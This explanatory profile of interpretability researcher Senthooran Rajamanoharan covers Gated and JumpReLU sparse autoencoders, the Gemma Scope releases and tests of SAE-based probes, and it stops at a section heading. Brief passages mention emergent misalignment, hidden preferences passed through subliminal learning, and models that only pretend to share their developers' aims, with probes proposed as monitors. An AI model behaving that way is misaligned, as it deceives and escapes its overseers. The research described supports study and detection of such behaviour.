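# Senthooran Rajamanoharan's work on sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment

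## Who he is and what his research tries to read inside a model

Senthooran Rajamanoharan is a researcher on Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads. Interpretability researchers study the intermediate numbers that a trained neural network computes and try to work out from them how it produces its outputs. The most recent public evidence of his position is from June 2026. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) lists him among its Google DeepMind authors, and GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forum LessWrong, includes a team post from the same month in its list of his writing.

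His best-known work began in 2024 with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a language model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. He and Arthur Conmy were joint first authors on *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which introduced the Gated SAE. Later that year, he was a core contributor to the paper on a second design, the JumpReLU SAE.

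In 2025 he turned to testing how useful SAEs were. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, lists him and Lewis Smith as equal first authors of the team's March report of negative results. He was also third of five authors on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. His work on SAEs that year was more mixed than those titles suggest. ML Anthology, an index of papers in the field, also credits him with a study that used SAEs to investigate hallucination and another whose title calls a puzzling class of SAE units "features, not bugs". By July 2026 the team had moved most of its effort to other topics, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

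Much of his other work is supervision. Rajamanoharan advised the mid-2025 papers on emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Alignment Forum posts also credit him and Nanda with running several projects in the ninth round of MATS, a research training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers. MATS's *winter 2024* page lists a main phase of 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work. One of the ninth-round projects tested how well models follow the written constitutions their developers train them on. Another used censored Chinese models as a test bed for interpretability methods, and two more studied how to tell why a model did something suspicious.

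### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers called an activation for each token. Researchers treat this list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number, which means thousands of dimensions in a large model. The residual stream is the vector for each token that is updated from layer to layer. Each layer reads from it and adds the result of its own computation, so by the last layer the stream holds the information the model uses to predict the next token.

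Those numbers have no labels, but most of Rajamanoharan's research rests on the working assumption that many concepts correspond to directions in this space. If a direction stands for "this text is in French", then the dot product of an activation with that direction measures how strongly the model represents the text as French. Adding more of that direction to the activation should also make the model behave as if the text were more French.

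*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which Rajamanoharan co-wrote, gives an unusually clear example of a single vector controlling a model's behaviour. It starts from other researchers' odd finding that if a model is told "You love cats" and then writes sequences of numbers, a second copy of the model trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats too. To find out what carried the preference, Blank and colleagues ran the model on the same inputs with the cat prompt and with a neutral one, then averaged the difference between the two sets of activations to get a single vector. When they added this vector to a model without the cat prompt, the model produced number sequences that still passed the preference on. Removing the vector from a model that did have the prompt eliminated nearly all of the effect.

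In the same experiments, adding the vector directly did not change the model's stated preferences for some animals. In one model, these included raccoons and giraffes, and the preferences for those two did not pass to the copy either. So a single direction can carry a disposition, but not every prompt can be reduced to one.

This method also requires someone to name the concept first. Researchers can look for a cat direction by comparing cat prompts with neutral prompts, but this won't reveal concepts no one thought to test. SAEs are an attempt to find the directions without specifying the concepts in advance.

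### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Early interpretability work studied individual neurons. A neuron is one of the units inside a layer, and its output is a single number, which makes it one axis of the space in which directions are defined. Researchers often found neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and they call such neurons polysemantic. A famous example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

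Early attempts to interpret neurons in language models went badly. Nick Cammarata recalls two from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In a small model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

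The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis. If an activation has n numbers in it, only n directions can all be at right angles to one another, so a model that gave each concept its own perpendicular direction could represent only n concepts. The hypothesis holds that models store far more than n concepts by letting the directions overlap a little. Overlap causes interference, since a strong signal along one direction also registers faintly along its neighbours. But any given text involves only a small share of the concepts a model can represent, so few are active at once and the interference stays small enough for the model to function. On this account, a single neuron responds to many concepts because their directions lean partly along its axis.

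That account is now in dispute. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its own evidence. When he retrained the old image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in a modern language model have either one role or one role that matters overwhelmingly more than the rest. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This was a fairly easy test, because the second model only had to tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text, and Tigges and colleagues grant that some neurons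 are genuinely polysemantic.

How much this would undercut SAEs depends on which part of the model they are applied to. The Goodfire study is about neurons in MLP layers. The residual stream is different because many layers write to it, and there is no special reason for its axes to line up with concepts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already written in a 2024 footnote that a sparse and faithful breakdown that people can interpret would be useful whether or not the superposition hypothesis is true.

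### The standard sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, it should be possible to learn the list. Two groups did this for language models in 2023, one led by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and one by Hoagy Cunningham. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took the Bricken version as the standard SAE and used it as the baseline for judging their own designs.

It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and gives a strength to each entry in the dictionary:

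f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The decoder then uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, with a direction (its column of the matrix W_dec) and a strength on the current token (its number in f(x)). A second matrix, W_enc, measures how much of each latent is present. The two b terms are learned offsets. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a latent can switch off completely. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has numbers.

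For example, suppose an activation is three numbers, x = (3, 4, 2), and the dictionary has six directions, each of length 1. For simplicity, b_dec is zero and the encoder measures each latent by the dot product of its direction with x.

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with x | Encoder offset | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | −4.5 | 0 |
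| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.8 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 6 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 1.2 | −4.5 | 0 |

All six latents overlap with x to some degree, which is the interference expected from superposition. The negative offsets push four of them below zero, and ReLU sets those to zero. The decoder adds up the remaining two, which reconstruct the activation exactly: 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). If latent 4 represented "legal language" and latent 3 "past tense", a researcher could read this activation as mostly legal language with some past tense.

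In the toy case the directions and offsets came ready-made. A real SAE has to learn them from a large collection of activations, usually from one chosen spot in the model, by adjusting its weights to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. In the toy case the error is zero and the strengths add up to 7, so the loss is 7λ. Latents 1, 2 and 3 could also have rebuilt x exactly, at strengths of 3, 4 and 2, but those add up to 9, so the penalty favours the shorter description.

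An SAE could cut the penalty in half by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

### Sparsity against fidelity

Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active per token, low. In the toy case, it is 2. Training cannot target L0 directly because a count changes in jumps, leaving no slope to follow. The L1 penalty is an imperfect substitute because it penalizes how strongly a latent activates as well as whether it is active. The Gated and JumpReLU designs aim to address this side effect.

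The other thing to measure is reconstruction fidelity. Squared error is one gauge, but an error that looks small on paper may fall on exactly the part of the activation the model needs. So Rajamanoharan and colleagues also used a measure called loss recovered. They replaced the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the language model carry on from there, and checked how much worse it got at predicting text:

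loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Here "loss" means the language model's prediction error, and "with zeros" means setting every value in the activation to zero. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.0, and that it rises to 2.4 with the SAE in place and to 10 with zeros. The SAE has then recovered 1 − 0.4/8, or 95%, of the loss. This result may be worse than it sounds, because zeroing out part of a model raises the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction can score in the nineties. A rise from 2.0 to 2.4 would be a serious drop in ability.

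λ sets the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. If the SAE drops latent 3 in the toy example and leaves latent 4 at a strength of 5, the reconstruction becomes (3, 4, 0). This adds 4 to the squared error and takes 2λ off the penalty. When λ is 1, dropping the latent raises the total. When λ is 3, it lowers the total from 21 to 19. L0 then falls from 2 to 1, and the description no longer includes the past tense.

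A λ near zero is no better, because the SAE then faces little penalty for activating many latents. It could activate latents 1, 2 and 3 for every token and perfectly rebuild any activation made of positive numbers, but those latents would only repeat the three numbers it started with.

A single score is therefore little help in judging whether one SAE design is better than another. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs of each design at a range of λ values and plotted a curve of loss recovered against L0 for each. The better design recovers more loss at the same L0. Neither measure shows whether a person can make sense of the latents, so the team also had human raters look at samples.

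Rajamanoharan's other main subject is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave broadly. His work on it also uses the idea of directions, this time to explain why this happens.

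## How Gated and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders work

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes a standard SAE underestimate how strongly its latents are active. Researchers call this shrinkage. The simplest case has a single latent and an activation whose true strength along that latent's direction is 1. With λ set to 1, training minimises

(1 − f)² + f

where f is the strength that the encoder assigns. At f = 1 the reconstruction is perfect and the total is 1. At f = 1/2 the squared error is 1/4 and the penalty is 1/2, which add up to 3/4, the lowest total possible. The SAE therefore settles on half the true value, even though it could have rebuilt the activation exactly.

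When the active latents are at right angles to one another, the strength of each falls by λ/2 in the same way. In the toy example with strengths of 5 and 2, a λ of 1 would reduce them to 4.5 and 1.5. Both latents would still be active, so the SAE would be less accurate but no sparser.

To measure shrinkage in real SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated the number by which the reconstructions must be divided to best fit the original activations. A score of 1 means no shrinkage. In the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, one of Google's open language models, the standard SAE with the heaviest penalty had a score of 0.77, so its reconstructions were too small by a factor of about 1.3.

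One way to correct the shrinkage is to scale the strengths back up after training. The team tried this on a small model by freezing all of a standard SAE's directions and training only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the team's new design. The penalty had evidently also led the SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling can't fix.

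### The Gated SAE

A standard encoder does two things with one set of numbers: it determines which latents are on and it estimates how strong they are. Only the first needs a sparsity penalty. The Gated SAE computes the two separately:

f(x) = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first factor is the gate, which equals 1 for a latent that is on and 0 for one that is off, and the second is the latent's estimated strength. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two latent by latent, so a latent whose gate is 0 contributes nothing, however large its estimated strength.

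A second full encoder matrix would make the SAE 50% bigger. To avoid this, the two halves of the encoder share weights. Each latent's row in W_mag is its row in W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number. The gate and the strength then depend on the same direction in the activation and can differ only in scale and offset, which adds two numbers per latent. Sharing weights doesn't seem to hurt performance, since the results were slightly worse when the team trained the two matrices independently.

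Training is harder, because the gate is a step and so, like L0, has no slope to follow. The loss gets around this with three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂(f(x))‖² + λ‖ReLU(π_gate(x))‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate(x)))‖²

Here π_gate(x) is the gate's raw number for each latent, before the step function. The first term is the usual reconstruction error, which trains the strengths and the dictionary. The second applies the L1 penalty only to the gate. The third requires the gate's raw numbers to produce a reasonable reconstruction of their own, because otherwise the penalty would push every gate shut.

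In a forum comment, Rajamanoharan explained why the team chose the third term. L1 training already seemed good enough at detecting which latents are on, even if it shrinks them, so the team reused it only for detection. He added that better options might exist.

The gate's raw values still shrink, but a frozen copy of the decoder stops this from affecting the dictionary. The third loss term can use this copy but not change it. Performance dropped when the team unfroze it.

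Running the decoder twice increases the computation for each training step by up to 50%. Training usually slows by much less than that, because most of the time goes to generating activations or reading them from disk. To keep the comparison fair, the team gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents.

The tests covered a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, with SAEs on the outputs of attention and MLP layers and on the residual stream. Gated SAEs gave a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity than standard SAEs at every site in Pythia and at all but one of the MLP and residual stream sites in Gemma-7B. At many sites, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents to recover as much loss as standard SAEs. The shrinkage score of Gated SAEs was close to 1.

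Standard SAEs tend to have many faintly active latents, which raise L0 and add little to the reconstruction. The team acknowledged that simply pruning these after training might have narrowed the Gated SAEs' lead. Human raters, who did not know which design a latent came from, found Gated latents at least comparable in interpretability to standard ones. The average difference was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2, too small to settle whether Gated latents were better.

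According to the paper's contributions statement, Rajamanoharan developed the architecture and the training method after discussions with Lewis Smith about shrinkage. He and Arthur Conmy ran the main experiments and led the writing.

### JumpReLU: a threshold for each latent

Because of the shared weights, a Gated encoder is mathematically the same as an ordinary encoder with JumpReLU in place of ReLU. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) built an SAE directly on JumpReLU, which removed the need for a separate gate and a third loss term.

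Call the number that the encoder computes for a latent z. JumpReLU compares this pre-activation with a threshold θ, which is positive and which each latent learns for itself:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a latent stands for French text. Its pre-activation on French text is 1.2. On English text it is 0.3, because other directions overlap a little with the latent's direction. An ideal encoder would output 1.2 on the French text and 0 on the English text.

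| Encoder | Output for noise (z = 0.3) | Output for signal (z = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| ReLU with the bias lowered by 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |

Plain ReLU lets the noise through, so the latent counts as active on English text and L0 goes up. Lowering the bias removes the noise but reduces the signal by the same amount. Lowering it by 0.3 would be enough here, but that would reduce the signal from 1.2 to 0.9. JumpReLU avoids this reduction because its threshold affects only whether the latent is active.

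The loss is simpler as well:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The last part is the number of active latents multiplied by λ. An active latent adds λ to the loss whether its strength is 0.6 or 60, so the penalty does not shrink the strength of active latents.

### Training through the jump

θ is hard to learn because small changes to it usually don't affect the loss. If θ moves from 0.50 to 0.51 in the example, the pre-activation 0.3 is still below it and 1.2 is still above it. The output and the loss stay the same, so the slope of the loss with respect to θ is zero. The loss changes only when θ crosses a pre-activation, and then it jumps.

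Averaged over all the text the model might process, though, the loss does have a slope. Some small share of tokens have a pre-activation between 0.50 and 0.51, and raising the threshold past them switches the latent off for that share. The average changes smoothly as θ moves. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope:

slope = (E[I(x) | z = θ] − λ) × p(θ)

where I(x) = 2θ d · (x − x̂), and d is the latent's direction. The last factor, p(θ), is how densely pre-activations are packed around the threshold. I(x) is the squared error that a latent saves by being on when it is right at its threshold (for this calculation, x̂ includes the latent at half strength). The E[ ] takes the average of this saving over such borderline cases.

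Suppose that θ is 0.5, λ is 0.2, and the other latents leave a gap of 0.8 along this latent's direction. Switching the latent on at a strength of 0.5 reduces the gap to 0.3, so the squared error falls by 0.55, from 0.64 to 0.09, while the penalty rises by 0.2. If the gap had been only 0.3, switching the latent on at the same strength would have overshot by 0.2. The squared error would have fallen by only 0.05, from 0.09 to 0.04, and the penalty would still have risen by 0.2.

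Gradient descent lowers the threshold θ, making the latent fire more often, when activations near the threshold reduce reconstruction error by more than λ on average, and raises θ when they reduce it by less.

The team estimated this slope from batches of examples using a straight-through estimator, an established method for training functions with jumps. The SAE computes its output with the real jump, but when training works backwards to adjust the parameters, it uses an artificial slope. That slope is zero outside a narrow window around θ, so only pre-activations inside the window influence the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that averaging the contributions of these pre-activations gives a standard statistical estimate of the true slope of the expected loss. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

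They scaled the activations to a standard size and chose a width of 0.001, so in the example only values between 0.4995 and 0.5005 would count. Rajamanoharan noted in a comment that hardly any of the 4,096 tokens in each batch fall in this window, even for the most active latents. The method still worked, and he guessed that this was because the threshold moves so little at each step that the noise averages out over many steps.

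The sparsity penalty adjusts only the thresholds. The SAE's other parameters are trained only to reconstruct the activation. According to Rajamanoharan, the team tried extending the artificial slopes to those parameters, but this worked less well.

According to the contributions statement, Rajamanoharan came up with the central idea of training with the gradient of the expected loss, and developed the method for estimating that gradient. He also trained all the SAEs in the experiments and led the writing, while Tom Lieberum ran the evaluations and the human rating study.

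### A mild improvement

By mid-2024 the main rival was the TopK SAE, from Leo Gao and colleagues. It keeps the K largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. This controls the sparsity exactly, but it gives a simple token as many latents as a complicated one, whereas a JumpReLU SAE can use more latents on some tokens than on others.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained all three designs on Gemma 2 9B, at three sites in each of three layers, with about 131,000 latents per SAE and 8 billion tokens of text. They measured fidelity mainly by how much the model's prediction error rose with the SAE in place. They did not use loss recovered, which makes SAEs look better by comparing that rise with the rise from replacing the activations with zeros, as their main measure.

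At equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs, and at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs, often slightly more so. They also took less compute to train than either, because they need neither the Gated SAE's extra loss term nor TopK's partial sorting.

In the blinded rating study, five people each rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs, giving 405 ratings. They answered yes, maybe or no to whether the latent mostly stood for a single thing. The three designs got similar ratings. In an automated test, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation for each latent and then used it to try to predict the latent's activity. The designs' average scores on this test also differed only slightly. With just 135 human ratings per design, the rating study could have missed a modest difference.

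The team called JumpReLU SAEs "a mild improvement" over existing methods, which seems right. The full results came from one model, although preliminary results on the Pythia models were very similar. The team also cautioned that nobody knew how well such measures tracked usefulness in practice, and this became their main concern the following year.

### Latents that fire too often

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have a known flaw in that a few of their latents fire on more than 10% of tokens and are often hard to interpret. In the Gemma 2 9B tests, fewer than 0.06% of latents fired this often, or under 80 in each SAE. But 50 such latents would account for at least five of those active on an average token, so anyone using the SAE would often encounter them.

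The L0 penalty is why some latents fire so often. Average L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so a latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as fifty latents that each fire on 1%. The penalty doesn't discourage replacing the fifty with the one if that helps the reconstruction.

Rajamanoharan, Callum McDougall and Lewis Smith described a fix in their section of the team's March 2025 post. They added a penalty term that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency. For a latent with frequency p, the total penalty is roughly proportional to p + p²/s, where s is the frequency above which the squared term is the larger of the two. The penalty on rare latents therefore barely changes. If s is 0.1, a latent that fires on half of all tokens has a penalty of 3.0, while fifty latents that each fire on 1% of tokens have a combined penalty of 0.55.

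This largely eliminated the high-frequency latents but slightly reduced fidelity. The modified SAEs still compared favourably with Gated and TopK SAEs on reconstruction, which helped to address a concern from the 2024 paper that JumpReLU might outperform Gated SAEs because of the high-frequency latents. When the team gave more weight to latents that fired often, the modified SAEs' latents also tended to be more interpretable than those of standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs seemed to do best at low L0.

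Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was progress. The penalty might split one uninterpretable latent into several that fire less often but are just as uninterpretable, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". Or the high-frequency latents might represent something real that nobody had yet interpreted, in which case removing them would be a mistake.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), which Rajamanoharan later co-wrote, supports the second possibility. The team took an SAE trained on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified the directions of its high-frequency latents, which they call dense. They removed those directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned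 dense latents again. So the dense latents reflect something in the activations and are not just a quirk of training.

Sun and colleagues found that most of the densest latents come in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. This makes sense if a pair represents a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent's strength is never negative and the SAE needs one latent for each sign. They identified several such quantities. Some latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. One pair affects how confident the model is in its next prediction. In the SAE they studied most closely, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the odds of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

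Another group of latents is more of a problem for SAEs in general, because they seem to stand for whatever the current text is about. One might track casinos in one document and healthcare in another. Steering the model along these directions changed its output in ways that an AI judge could usually match to examples from the same text. When the examples came from other texts, the judge could not make a match in 53 to 80% of cases for the best-performing pairs. If this reading is correct, some directions have no fixed meaning for an SAE to find.

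Sun and colleagues say their findings challenge ad hoc penalties for removing dense latents, and they cite Rajamanoharan's penalty as an example. But they explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer concepts. A penalty based only on frequency can't be used to separate these mixtures from the dense latents they explained.

### Gemma Scope and its successor

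Training SAEs for a whole model is too expensive for most academic groups. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) made a large set of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 available for anyone to download. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in the 2B and 9B models, and on the residual stream at three layers of the 27B model. The smallest SAEs had about 16,000 latents and trained on 4 billion tokens, while the largest had about a million latents and trained on 16 billion.

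The main release had more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different levels of sparsity. Training them took more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3. Rajamanoharan developed the architecture and led the training of the SAEs.

Outside researchers have used the collection, including the lead authors on the dense latents study, who were at MIT and ETH Zürich. Google DeepMind said in its announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) that the original Gemma Scope also enabled research on hallucination, identifying secret knowledge in models and training safer models.

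The successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out on 19 December 2025 and covers the Gemma 3 models. McDougall led the project. Rajamanoharan is one of six authors on the paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), and its contributions statement credits him with the JumpReLU architecture.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
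| Layers | All in 2B and 9B, three in 27B | All |
| Latents per SAE | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Chat-tuned models | Three layers of 9B | Every size |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |

The new release also has many transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce what an MLP layer computes instead of reconstructing a single activation. Some span several layers, which helps researchers trace a computation from one layer to the next. The SAEs use Matryoshka training, in which nested portions of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation on their own. This reduces feature absorption, a flaw in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over part of its role.

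Despite Sun and colleagues' paper on dense latents, McDougall and colleagues kept a penalty on high-frequency latents, adapting Rajamanoharan's version. With an aggressive setting, they eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that latents that fire more often are slightly less interpretable. If Sun and colleagues are right that many dense latents carry real signals, the new SAEs must either spread those signals over rarer latents or reconstruct them less well.

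Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* post presents the release as a useful tool for other researchers and notes that the team had already made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

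## Why his team stopped putting sparse autoencoders first

### Looking for a task SAEs could win

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss the concepts that a model uses. Researchers can't check this directly in a language model because they have no list of its true concepts to compare the latents with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested SAEs on artificial data made from known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features, though the share recovered could be quite different in a real model.

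In March 2025, Smith and colleagues had taken a more practical approach to the missing list of concepts. They doubted that a single set of true concepts exists, and they thought interpretability could do without one. A rough understanding might be enough to debug a strange failure, or to catch a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with such hard tasks, they should already be useful for easier ones. So the team looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about, and compared SAEs on it with the best simple method available. They would have been encouraged even if SAEs had performed only nearly as well.

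The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat-tuned model. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

The usual tool for this job is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with labelled examples. It gives each activation x a score:

score = w · x + b

Training adjusts the direction w and the offset b until harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. Every number in the activation can contribute, so researchers also call this a dense probe. A sparse probe works on the SAE's latents instead and may use only k of them:

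score = w₁f₁(x) + … + w_k f_k(x) + b

The team expected linear probes to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, because linear probes learn from labels and SAEs don't. They expected sparse probes to do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts, which come from different sources than the training data. A linear probe draws on thousands of numbers, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, such as punctuation. A probe with only a few latents, perhaps for danger or violence, would be less able to do that.

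### The harmful-intent experiment

Smith, Rajamanoharan and Conmy trained the probes on 4,046 examples and held back another 1,014 from the same sources for validation. The OOD set had 3,850 examples from other datasets. To make the task harder, they disguised some of the harmful prompts and wrapped some alarming text in innocent requests, such as asking how many words it contained. The disguises and innocent requests in the OOD set were different from those in the training set.

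They took activations from layer 20 and measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

| Probe | Same sources as training | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Much worse, even on the training set | Below the linear probe |
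| Sparse probe with about 20 latents | Near perfect | Clearly below the linear probe |
| Linear probe on SAE reconstructions | Less than 0.003 below the linear probe | 0.04 to 0.05 below the linear probe |

This was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Sparse probes fit the training data well but generalized less well to new prompts, while the linear probe made almost no mistakes anywhere. Its success surprised them almost as much as the SAEs' failure, and they suggested that developers could use linear probes to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute. The baseline score was already 0.999, so SAEs could at best have tied it.

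The team wondered whether the problem was with these particular SAEs rather than the general approach. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's replies, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in conversation. The team tried training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the old ones on it. Both helped by about the same amount, and fine-tuning closed around half the gap to the linear probe. With fine-tuned SAEs, the best single latent came close to the probe in some cases. Other variations made no clear difference, including adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data.

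A linear probe on SAE reconstructions can use every active latent at once, so the limit on the number of latents can't explain why it does worse than a probe on the original activations. The SAE must have lost some of the relevant information when it reconstructed the activation. The loss mattered little on held-out prompts from the training sources, where the probe's score fell by about 0.002, but on OOD prompts the score fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones.

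### A question mark and some explanations

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing spurious differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for telling the two apart was a latent for question marks. The team checked the data and found that the harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They found other giveaways in the formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before running the final tests.

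The team trained the linear probe on data it had cleaned with the help of SAEs, which complicates the comparison a little. Without the cleaning, the probe might have learned the same false cues and done worse on new prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought they could probably have found the cues in other ways given more time.

The question-mark latent is also a problem for the original prediction. The team had hoped that a sparse probe would pick out the real signs of harm and ignore accidental ones. But an accidental cue can have its own latent, and a probe that selects latents by how well they separate the training examples will select it if it separates them well. The team gave this as one explanation for the failure.

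The team also considered other explanations. The SAE's dictionary might lack some of the directions that make up harmful intent, or have learned them badly, in which case better training could help. Or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not give a good sparse probe. That would be more worrying for anyone who hoped to use SAEs to find concepts like this. The label might also just depend on the judgement of whoever wrote it, though it would then be surprising that linear probes generalised so well. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true.

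A commenter on their post raised a different possibility, that the model may have its own concept that is very close but not identical to harmful intent as the datasets define it. An SAE that found this concept would score worse than a probe that learned the datasets' version, even though interpretability researchers should want the model's version. The commenter suggested testing SAEs on predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it was about to refuse.

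### The same contest on 113 datasets

A result for one concept in one model is weak evidence about SAEs in general. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Rajamanoharan, ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page or whether one sentence logically followed from another. Their main results were for Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs, and they repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B with another group's SAEs.

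For each task, they trained a classifier on the k latents whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples, with k set to 16 or 128. They compared it with five ordinary methods that worked directly on the activations, including logistic regression (a linear probe), nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

Training many SAEs and reporting the best could have exaggerated their value, so Kantamneni and colleagues used a stricter test that they called the quiver of arrows. It simulates a practitioner who tries several methods on validation data and uses whichever does best. The researchers measured the chosen method's score on fresh test data, first with only the five ordinary methods available and then with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the average test score.

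With plenty of balanced training data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the average if it sometimes scores best on validation data by luck.

The team had expected little from SAEs in such easy conditions, so they also tested harder ones. They cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes had the best validation scores on up to 40 tasks in these conditions, but the average test score still did not meaningfully improve.

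They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Corrupted labels make validation scores unreliable, so here they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression and found that the SAE probe did no better.

To test whether SAEs cope better with unfamiliar data, Kantamneni and colleagues used eight out-of-distribution datasets. Three of these translated the prompts into another language, three altered names or swapped historical figures for cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of existing language tests. Logistic regression generalised better than the SAE probe overall. They also found that simple methods could match SAEs at spotting false cues and poor-quality data. For example, they could find a false cue by looking at the pretraining texts that a linear probe scored highest.

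In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. That would weaken the case for the Gated and JumpReLU designs, whose main selling point was better reconstruction at the same sparsity.

### Sam Marks's objection

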